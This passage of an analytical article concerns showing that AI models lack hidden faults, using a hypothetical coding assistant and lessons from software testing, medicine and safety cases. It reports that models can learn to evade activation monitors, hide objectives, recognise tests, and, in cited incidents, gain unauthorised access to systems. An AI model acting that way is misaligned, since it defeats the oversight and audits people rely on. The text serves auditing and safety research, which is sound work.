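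The most serious failure happens when the model learns in training to avoid the signal. Suppose the company removes the 12 bad transcripts it found and trains the assistant on the rest. The signal ranked the remaining eight bad transcripts too low, so any bad behaviour the assistant learns from them is likely to be the kind that the signal misses. Penalising the signal's activity directly would push the assistant harder to avoid it, because the assistant could improve its score either by writing safer code or by representing the holes differently. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* cites work from 2025 in which models learned through reinforcement learning to evade some monitors of this kind.

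Anthropic never used feature activity as a direct training signal for Claude Mythos Preview, though it sometimes fixed training problems that the features had revealed. Fixing a broken task is much safer than penalising the feature, but repeated fixes can still favour problems that the features miss. The company should reserve at least one signal that it never uses in training decisions. If fewer transcripts are flagged after an update, it should reintroduce the old fault in a copy of the new model and check that the signal still ranks transcripts showing the fault near the top.

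## How software testing, medicine and hazard analysis argue for absence

Software engineers have long scored their tests on faults they inserted themselves, which is the same idea as putting an old fault back into a model to check that a signal still detects it. Doctors, vets and safety engineers also have to judge searches that found nothing, and have had decades to learn how such judgements go wrong. The coding-assistant company could adopt some methods from these fields almost unchanged, but other methods rely on facts about programs, diseases or machines that don't hold for networks.

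### Testing software that must almost never fail

The computer scientist Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Testing all $2^{54}$ possible pairs, at tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A modern processor doing a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but a circuit for 64-bit numbers accepts $2^{128}$ pairs, which is still too many to test.

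Dijkstra concluded that engineers can't show such a device to be correct while treating it as a black box, so they have to use its internal structure. His remark about testing applies unchanged to networks, because it rests on the difference between an existence claim and an absence claim. His remedy applies only in part, because he wanted programmers to structure their programs so that other people could check them piece by piece, and training doesn't arrange a network to make it easy to check.

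In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software fails about once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy running, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000.

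Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, then

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another $t_0$ hours without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. The requirement isn't unreasonable, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

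Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the faults that cause most failures show up first. In one program Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. They extrapolated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, which makes the failure-free hours recorded before it weaker evidence of reliability.

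The company can gather test evidence faster than an aircraft maker, because it can run many copies of its assistant at once and count requests instead of hours. By the rule of three, three billion clean requests would show a failure rate below one in a billion. At 10,000 requests a second, that takes about three and a half days. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that once computers make very long tests feasible, the evidence is limited by how far people trust the test equipment and the oracle, the check that decides whether each output is right. The company's oracle is whatever scans the assistant's code for security holes. If it can't recognise a certain kind of hole, three billion clean requests are no evidence about that kind. The requests also have to resemble real use.

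Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and compare the answers. Suppose each version fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail together on one input in a million. But some inputs are harder than others. If all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version fails a tenth of the time, both fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate versions did improve reliability, though by much less than independence would imply. The company should expect the same when it puts one monitor behind another, because a session that resembles routine use may get past both a probe and a language model.

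A good record doesn't add much confidence either. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ and nobody has other grounds for trusting it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten safe releases in a row would give the company's eleventh a 92% chance of being safe, if the new model resembles the old ones.

### Scoring the tests themselves

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs at least once during its tests. A test can't find a bug in a line it never runs. Even high coverage doesn't rule out bugs, because a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault, just as a reviewer can understand a network's feature without noticing that it is dangerous.

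Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the existing tests of five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. They measured each suite's sensitivity to planted faults by mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change such as a reversed condition or a missing call, and counts how many of these "mutants" the suite detects.

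Test suites with higher coverage did detect more mutants, but largely because they contained more tests. For Joda Time, a library that handles dates, the rank correlation between coverage and detection was at least 0.80 across suites of all sizes and practically zero among suites of the same size. For another program, the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 when suite size was held fixed. Stricter definitions of coverage, including one close to what is required by aviation rules for the most critical software, made little difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that measuring coverage is useful for finding where tests are missing, but that a high level of coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

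Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object that nobody writes tests by drawing a fixed number at random. Coverage and size also rise together, so holding size fixed is bound to weaken the correlation between coverage and fault detection. They instead took 231 real faults and built suites by adding a test only when it reached new code, or only when it detected a new mutant. Both kinds of suite caught more faults than random suites of the same size. When the researchers cut large suites down, most suites that still detected every mutant still caught the real fault, while suites that kept only their full coverage lost much of their ability to catch it.

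Coverage therefore seems useful for deciding what to examine next but unreliable for judging which faults remain. The same is probably true of neural networks, so the company should choose its search methods by how many planted faults they catch rather than how many features they label.

Software engineers have to ask whether mutants resemble real bugs, as the company has to ask whether planted circuits resemble real ones. The engineers can check, because they have archives of real bugs together with the tests that expose them. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just) reports that mutant detection correlated with the detection of 357 real faults, even after controlling for code coverage. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. Only about half of the real faults had a strongly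 coupled mutant (roughly, one that the same tests detect), and only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to any real fault.

A test suite can catch a fault that has no close mutant, so these figures aren't miss rates. But they concern ordinary programming slips, which people have studied for decades, and nobody has a comparable archive of dangerous circuits that arose naturally. The company earlier allowed a one-in-twenty chance that its search could not detect a natural circuit, which now looks optimistic. If that chance were one in four, a clean result would lower a 10% prior only to 3.1%, rather than to 1.1%.

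Mutation testing also has a counting problem that the company could easily repeat. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Identifying them by hand takes too long, so Inozemtseva and Holmes followed common practice and assumed that any mutant the complete set of tests missed was of this kind. This assumption excluded 35% of the mutants in one program. An audit team that fails to find a planted fault may similarly decide that the planting didn't work and drop that copy from the results. Before the search begins, the company should confirm that each planted fault produces security holes, and it should then count every copy.

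### Residual risk and proof

Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed treating it like a survey of wildlife. If $f_1$ of the behaviours seen in $n$ random inputs have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is approximately

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

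With 20 such behaviours in a million inputs, the estimated chance is one in 50,000. If the program hasn't crashed so far and a crash would count as a new behaviour, this is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes it. In 2021 Böhme and two colleagues showed that this simple estimate can badly understate the remaining risk for the most popular fuzzers. These save promising inputs and build on them, so the chance of hitting a bug rises during the campaign.

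The company could apply the formula to its own random sample of real requests by counting the patterns of active features that occurred only once. If a million requests contain 2,000 such patterns, about 0.2% of future requests will produce a pattern that wasn't in the sample. That is a useful estimate of how often the assistant will go beyond what reviewers have studied. It puts an upper limit on the risk from a backdoor only if the trigger produces a pattern that the dictionary registers as new, and it doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random.

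Formal verification goes further by proving that a program does what its specification says. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of C, which a team led by Gerwin Klein verified in 2009. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by checking the compiled program directly. But a proof can't remove a mistake in the specification, as Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out in 1993. They thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

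Nobody can yet write an exact specification for "helpful code without security holes", as researchers can for a network that picks the largest of four numbers, so the company can't follow seL4 very far. But it can copy seL4's practice of listing what a proof assumes. For example, a bound calculated from a network's weights usually treats arithmetic as exact, while the deployed assistant rounds its numbers and may use less precise weights to run faster.

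### Negative results in medicine

In 1995 the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned doctors about trials that find no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Many of these trials were too small to show whether the treatments differed, but people call them negative, which suggests that the treatments work equally well. One of their examples compared treatments for internal bleeding. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the data were compatible with a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

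*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the title of their article, is too strong if taken literally, since a clean result from a sensitive search does lower the probability of a fault. The article's practical advice still applies fully to networks. Just as a trial should report how large a difference it can rule out, a search of a network should report which faults it would probably have caught.

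Even a measured sensitivity can be misleading if researchers measured it on easy cases, a problem called spectrum bias that David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978. A blood test for bowel cancer detected nearly all the cancers in an early study of patients with advanced disease, but later missed many in patients with earlier cancers. In 1999 Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues found that studies comparing known patients with healthy people overstated a test's diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of its accuracy, about threefold. If a test seems to be right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, correcting for that overstatement would lower both percentages to about 84%.

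A fault that researchers plant by training on thousands of examples may be as easy to detect as an advanced cancer. The company should therefore plant some faults that appear in half of the relevant requests and others that appear in one request in 10,000, and report sensitivity separately for each frequency. The harmless copies should also be hard to tell from the faulty ones. A model trained on legitimate code that handles security flaws would test an auditor's false alarm rate much better than an unmodified model.

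Screening programmes also get evidence from what happens to people after a clear result. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. Suppose a round of breast screening finds 600 cancers, and doctors diagnose another 250 as interval cancers. Screening caught 600 of the 850, or 71%. The true sensitivity could be higher, because some of the 250 tumours may have started growing after the screen. It could also be lower, because some of the 600 might never have caused symptoms, and cancers like those don't show up as interval cancers when screening misses them. Radiologists then check the earlier images to see which of the 250 tumours were already visible.

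The company can do this better than a hospital can. If a security hole turns up after a clean audit, investigators can repeat the search on exactly the same weights and find out whether the tool missed the circuit or a reviewer dismissed it, provided the company has kept every released model and its audit records. But a hidden security hole may never be discovered, whereas cancers usually are eventually. A low count of incidents after clean audits is therefore reassuring only if customers would have noticed the holes and reported them.

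### Certifying a herd free of disease

Vets often have to certify that a country or region is free of an animal disease without testing every animal. They start by choosing a design prevalence, the smallest level of infection that the survey must be able to detect. Suppose they choose 1% and their test detects 90% of infected animals. If the disease is present at that level, each randomly chosen animal has a $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ chance of testing positive. All $n$ animals test negative with probability $0.991^n$, so the vets need

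$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.991} \approx 331.4$$

If 332 animals all test negative on an imperfect test, vets can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are infected. With a perfect test, they would need 299 animals. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% are infected, they would need 3,328 animals using the imperfect test.

The certificate reads "free of disease", although the survey has ruled out only infection at or above 1%. Vets can go from one to the other because a contagious disease that has been in a herd for some time will usually have spread to more than a few animals, so a level below 1% is unlikely to last. The company can't get from "less than 1%" to "none" in this way, because dangerous circuits don't spread through a network, and one harmful unit among 12 million can stay alone indefinitely. It can still adopt the vets' practice of stating, before a search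 starts, the smallest problem the search must detect, so that nobody can adjust the figure afterwards to fit the result.

Infected animals also tend to be in the same herds, which simple random sampling doesn't account for. Suppose the vets want to detect a disease that affects 1% of herds and 20% of the animals in each of those herds. Testing 15 animals in an infected herd detects the disease about 95% of the time. To be 95% confident of detecting at least one infected herd, the vets have to test 15 animals in each of 315 herds, or 4,725 animals in total. The fault the company fears is clustered in a similar way, because it affects only requests about a particular customer, and perhaps not all of those. A random sample of 332 requests would probably include very few that could reveal it, so the company should sample customers first and then test several requests about each.

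Old surveys lose value because new animals may bring the disease in. Tony Martin, Angus Cameron and Matthias Greiner set out a method in 2007 that discounts earlier evidence by the chance of introduction, $i$, in each period. If $P$ is the probability of infection at the start of a period, then without new testing it rises to

$$P' = P + i - P\,i$$

Suppose a survey finds no infection, which lowers the probability of infection from 50% to 4.8%. If the infection has a 5% chance of being introduced each year, that probability rises to 9.5% after one year and 26% after five.

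Updating the assistant is like adding new animals to a herd. If each monthly update has a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous circuit, a 4.8% probability that the assistant contains one grows to about 16% in a year. Between updates the weights don't change, so evidence about what they contain, unlike evidence about a herd, doesn't go out of date. But an entirely new model is more like a different herd, so a clean search of its predecessor is only indirect evidence about it, like a good track record.

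### Organising the search for hazards

These methods all assume that people know what they are looking for. Safety engineers use several hazard analysis procedures to try to list what to look for.

| Method | Where it starts | How it could apply to the coding assistant | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each component, and each way it could fail | The scanner that checks generated code crashes, and the code goes out unchecked | Harm from several parts that each work as intended |
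| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Each flow in the design, combined with guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" | "Other than": the assistant receives another customer's files | Harm that the design itself intends or allows |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Each action by which one part controls another | A reviewer approves code before the scan has finished | Anything absent from the analysts' picture of who controls what |

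An FMEA team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores to decide which failures to deal with first. STPA, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, includes accidents in which nothing breaks, because analysts consider whether each control action could be harmful if somebody omits it, carries it out, does it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or too late.

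There is little evidence on how much these methods miss, and what exists is discouraging. In 2009 Nada Shebl and two colleagues had two hospital teams each carry out an FMEA of the same process, the use of two antibiotics. Only about a sixth of the failures appeared on both teams' lists. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that prevents car collisions and got similar results from both, although advocates of STPA report that it finds hazards the older methods overlook. The results of an analysis may depend as much on who carries it out as on which method they use.

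The company can use all three methods on the system around the model, meaning the scanners, gates, reviewers and customers. It can't carry out an ordinary FMEA on the network's own parts, because an unlabelled feature has no intended function, so nobody can say what its failure would be. The company can still have two teams separately list the mechanisms it should search for. If the lists overlap as little as the hospital teams' lists did, many mechanisms are probably missing from both.

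Hazard analysis also has more effect if it comes early. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much current work on advanced AI for treating a system as safe because its developer can't find a problem when it is ready for release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. The company could, for example, remove insecure programs from its training data instead of just searching the finished assistant for whatever it learned from them. However, the effect of changing the training data is much harder to predict than the effect of a stronger fan blade, which engineers can calculate, so the company would still have to search the finished model.

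### Safety work that could not have found a problem

In 2017 the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander described probative blindness, in which a safety activity makes people more confident although it has no real ability to reveal a problem. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest and hard-working, because the activity produces reports and meetings, and people can take the amount of work as evidence.

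The crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a well-known example of unearned confidence. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after its operators had commissioned a large safety review. The official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the review had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, and that a large share of the hazards it listed had been left open or unclassified.

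By Bayes' rule, a clean result from a check that could not have detected a problem should not change the odds that the problem is present. Interpretability checks can be blind in this way for many reasons. A company could produce thousands of pages of clean results by searching a dictionary trained on text that never contained the trigger, or by using an automatic labeller whose settings stop it from answering properly. Jedryszek and Crook made the labeller mistake and found it through their controls.

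Planted faults can show whether a tool misses faults, but not whether a company would explain away any alarm the tool raised. The company can test for that by writing down, before a search starts, which result would make it delay the release and who has the authority to decide. If nobody can name such a result, the search may still teach the company something about its model, but it should not be used to argue that the model is safe.

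## Writing and reviewing the safety argument

The coding-assistant company now has to turn its searches, samples and ablations into an argument that people outside the project can check. The usual format is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other British industries later adopted them.

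### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a top claim, divides it into sub-claims and gives evidence for each. It also lists defeaters, which are specific reasons the argument might fail. The company's top claim might be that, for three months after release, the assistant will write a security hole in response to at most one request in 9,000. This figure comes from the earlier formula for inputs inside and outside the tested domain, and it holds only if all four sub-claims in the table are true.

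| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| On the 15 standard forms, the assistant writes a hole at most once in 100,000 requests | 300,000 random requests produced no holes | The scanner can't recognise some kinds of hole |
| The assistant behaves in real use as it does in tests | Steering it towards or away from "this is a test" doesn't make it write holes | The steering captures only part of how it recognises tests |
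| At most 1% of real requests fall outside the forms, and the gate stops 99% of those | People labelled a random sample of real requests, and the gate stopped all 300 outside requests in a trial | A new kind of customer sends different requests |
| The assistant stays the same for three months | The company has locked its weights and instructions | An engineer changes a tool that the assistant uses |

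Mechanistic evidence appears only in the second row, where it helps show that the company can rely on its behavioural tests. More behavioural tests couldn't settle that sub-claim, because they would show only how the assistant behaves in tests. But the steering result is also clean, so the company needs to answer the defeater for it. The company could train copies that write holes only when they believe nobody is testing them, and check whether the same steering exposes those copies.

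A case also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for giving evidence for a claim of "no risk" of novel cyberattacks but no argument connecting the two. Writers can easily make the same mistake with interpretability. If a company searches the dictionary for a circuit and doesn't find it, that is evidence, but to conclude that the circuit is probably absent, the company must also argue that the dictionary would have represented it and that the reviewers would have recognised it.

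Developers tend to overlook defeaters in their own safety cases. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on how a system could fail. Some AI researchers now want outside experts to write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were never meant to accompany safety cases. A developer can get much of the benefit without a second document if it pays outsiders to look for defeaters and publishes the ones it can't answer.

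### How confident a reader can be

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of an argument that a model can't give meaningful help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need 99.3% confidence in each component:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95, \qquad 1 - 7 \times 0.007 \approx 0.95$$

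Multiplying the confidences assumes that the components fail independently. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a minimum overall confidence that holds however the failures are related.

By that sum, each of the company's four sub-claims needs 98.75% confidence for an overall 95%. If each has only 95%, the company can be sure of only 80% overall. More testing can reduce some of the doubt. About 460,000 clean requests, instead of 300,000, would raise the statistical confidence in the first sub-claim from 95% to 99%, but they wouldn't reveal anything the scanner is unable to detect.

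Searches of a network's internals rarely give such high confidence. Even on favourable assumptions, the company's search for a customer-specific circuit left a 1.1% chance that one existed, which would be too much doubt for one component out of seven.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for one claim could help. As with repeated searches, the gain depends on the arguments not sharing flaws. A company can also make a weaker claim that it can support with more confidence, such as a limit on the probability of harm instead of no risk at all.

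To make the probabilities in a safety case less subjective, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who estimate them. Other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, but similar models may share a misconception, so a repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence, though they think trying to do so improves a safety case.

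### How interpretability rates as a safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) rates 16 kinds of argument by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give at best, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. It includes two uses of interpretability. In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model may attempt something harmful and claims that safeguards would stop it. For example, staff might shut the model down if a monitor of its internals detects dangerous planning. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model wouldn't attempt the harm. Researchers might find the model's internal belief about whether it is safe to misbehave, strengthen it, and see whether the model then misbehaves.

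| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability for control | Weak, or weak to moderate in the fuller discussion | Strong | Strong |
| Interpretability for trustworthiness | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring the model's written reasoning, for control | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Testbeds, in which developers must solve a planted problem | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

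"Strong" in the third column means that the argument could reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level on its own. Interpretability gets this rating for an ideal version, in which researchers show that no dangerous reasoning is happening anywhere in the model. That is the broadest kind of absence claim, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may not work at a fine enough resolution to support it. They say that the moderately practical versions of the trustworthiness argument would not be strong. Anyone who quotes the "strong" rating should therefore say which version it describes.

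The ratings date from March 2024. The trustworthiness argument has since become more practical, and Anthropic's suppression of test-related features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 resembles the experiment Clymer and colleagues imagined. Monitoring written reasoning now looks less dependable, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Clymer and colleagues also suggest a demanding testbed for interpretability. Evaluators train one model that misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs and another that behaves well more consistently. The developers must then identify which is which, using only inputs where both models behave the same. Success would show that their interpretability tools add something to ordinary testing.

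### What the evidence is for

Researchers disagree about whether a safety case needs evidence from inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that showing a model has no hidden objective requires such evidence. A model that conceals its objective in every test produces the same results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to put limits on its bias.

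Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 governance instruments, including laws and voluntary frameworks. In the seven they examined most closely, independent verifiers never had enough access to check all the required claims. They propose that developers who already let outsiders test models before release also let them use probes and activation patching (replacing an activation with one from another run) and compare the model before and after training.

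Their central argument also applies to internal evidence, because a probe gives the same clean result whether a model has no hidden objective or has one the probe fails to detect. And tests are worthless only if a model hides perfectly. The best method on AuditBench, which didn't examine model internals, exposed behaviours 58% of the time in models trained to hide them. Internal evidence is most valuable when a model hides well in tests but not from the tool used to examine its internals.

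Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability can't yet fill the gap. They cite the 2025 auditing game as a success for it. The teams with interpretability tools did better in that game than the team without access to the training data, but this comparison can't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that understanding a model's internals should not be the decisive condition for using it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on examinations, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want regulators to approve each use of a model in the same way, since a model that does one task well may do badly at a similar one.

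They also cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, in which hazard information was detectable in a model's internal representations 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its output. A lack of monitoring can be a more urgent problem than opacity. One review found that only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a study to track the device's performance after release.

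Konrad and colleagues propose a standard called Verification Coverage, which is unrelated to how much of a network researchers have explained. It asks whether

- real use stays within the approved domain,
- somebody can check the outputs,
- somebody monitors performance after release,
- a named party is responsible,
- affected people can appeal,
- and the approval has clear conditions for withdrawal.

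Approval requires passing all six. But one suggested indicator for checking outputs is only whether each output is checked. The company's scanner would satisfy this indicator even if it couldn't recognise the security holes that matter.

The comparison with surgeons also depends on failures becoming visible. Patients and colleagues notice many surgical mistakes, but nobody may notice a hidden security hole until an attacker uses it. Konrad and colleagues do accept internal evidence as one input among several, and say it can reveal failures that tests miss. Their approach may need no interpretability when a person reliably checks every answer before anyone acts on it. If the worst failure could stay hidden for a year and then do irreversible damage, withdrawing approval would come too late, and evidence from inside the model becomes much more valuable.

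In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of software agents, Josiah Dykstra (2026) assumes that nobody will fully understand these systems, so organisations should make themselves accountable for what they don't know. His six conditions also suit a safety case that uses interpretability. The case should state its scope and assumptions, let others inspect its evidence, assign responsibility, list what remains unknown, allow people to act on what they learn, and stay up to date.

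Dykstra also gives reasons to doubt that society can supervise AI agents as it supervises professionals. A colleague who signs off on a change is responsible for it and can say "I don't know". When an AI agent approves a change, nobody is responsible for it unless the organisation makes someone responsible, and the agent may sound equally confident whether or not it has good grounds. Agents also produce work faster than existing review procedures can handle, and outsiders can influence agents through the documents the agents read.

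Listing unknowns won't reveal a backdoor, though, and Dykstra doesn't claim that accountability removes the risk. The list could also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made. The list is most useful when each item states who is responsible for it and what happens as a result. If the company writes "we have not tested prompts in Portuguese", it should also name the person who will block those prompts until someone has tested them.

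### What developers claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from numbered claims, much like a safety case. One of its headings is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It treats these findings as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

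Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose the first of four pieces leaves a 10% chance of misalignment and each of the other three halves the odds. The chance falls to 1.4%. If the other three share a weakness and together halve the odds only once, it falls only to 5.3%. One possible shared weakness is that models may recognise when they are being tested, which could affect both the current assessment and the company's experience with earlier models.

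For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is very unlikely. That is sensible for behaviour that may have a rare trigger. The report's limitations section also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company acknowledged that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

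In its earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used interpretability to support its other tests, as in the second row of the coding assistant's case. It listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" as evidence that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment, alongside work on evaluation awareness and exercises with deliberately flawed models.

Developers also revise their conclusions. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

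The search for further incidents shows how to word a clean result and how one can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the search, and "found no other cases of similar or worse severity".

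That sentence is well qualified because it specifies a severity level, and the text around it states the population and the method. The wider search also found all four known incidents again. Even if those four were a fair test, finding them all is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. The search covered transcripts rather than a network, but a team that searched a dictionary and found nothing could report the same details.

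METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) received a draft of an internal review, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report. The misalignment section of the August report got a much lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Reviewers with only a report can check its reasoning, but not whether a search was as sensitive as the developer believes.

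METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on AI systems that automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore accept a report's overall conclusion and still dispute a claim that determines what the developer should do next.

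### A worked audit

Suppose the company audits its assistant before a release. From 100,000 transcripts, reviewers read the 700 that score highest on an internal signal and 300 drawn at random from the rest. They find 11 security holes, all in the 700 high-scoring transcripts and all involving one customer. Researchers trace the holes to a feature, ablate a set of attention heads, and search the altered model for similar circuits that affect other customers. They also sample the dictionary. For each finding, the table gives a claim that it supports and a stronger one that it doesn't.

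| Finding | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| 11 holes in 700 flagged transcripts, none in 300 random ones | "We found 11 holes. At most 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain a hole our reviewers would recognise." | "Only 11 of the 100,000 transcripts contain holes." |
| Suppressing one feature cuts holes from 40% to 10% of new prompts naming the customer, and none of 99 random directions has a similar effect | "This feature contributes to the holes on prompts naming this customer." | "We know how the assistant writes security holes." |
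| After the ablation, 300 new prompts naming the customer produce no holes, and ordinary coding tests still pass | "On prompts like these, the altered assistant writes holes less than 1% of the time." | "We have removed the fault." |
| The altered model relearns the fault from 50 examples, while a model that never had it needs 2,000 | "Much of the mechanism probably remains in the weights." | "The fault will return with the next update." |
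| A search that found 57 of 60 planted circuits finds none affecting other customers | "Circuits like the ones we planted are now less likely to be present." | "No other customer is affected." |
| 3,000 random live dictionary units include no unsafe ones, and the labeller recognised 45 of 50 known unsafe units | "With 90% confidence, at most 0.125% of the live units are unsafe by our test." | "At least 99.8% of the network's features are safe." |

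The fourth row shows that a company can also overstate bad news. If a model relearns a fault quickly, the company has good reason to test every update, but the next update may not restore the fault.

The company also has to reconsider its starting probability for the fifth row. It had put the chance of a customer-specific circuit at 10% before it found a real one. Finding one suggests that whatever caused it may have produced others. If the company now puts the chance of another at 30%, the clean search lowers it to between 4% and 11%, depending on how likely the search is to be unable to detect natural circuits.

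Some of the supported claims are too weak to justify a release. A limit of 1% would allow 100 holes a month for a customer who sends 10,000 requests. The company therefore runs 300,000 new prompts naming that customer through the altered assistant. If none produces a hole that the scanner detects, the limit falls to one in 100,000. The company also tests the scanner on holes of the kind already found.

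In its final statement, the company reports that it found a fault affecting one customer, disabled it, and saw no recognisable holes in the 300,000 prompts. It adds that much of the mechanism may remain, that another such circuit could exist, and that the search covered only circuits visible in its dictionary. Its managers may decide this is enough for a low-stakes coding tool but not for software that controls medical equipment.

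### A reviewer's checklist

1. Population. Ask exactly what the team searched or sampled, such as transcripts, neurons or live dictionary units, and what it left out. If the team studied a dictionary, send back any claim about the whole network that doesn't justify the step.
2. Coverage measure. Ask for the measure, its denominator and the layer. A high average is little comfort if the feared mechanism is rare.
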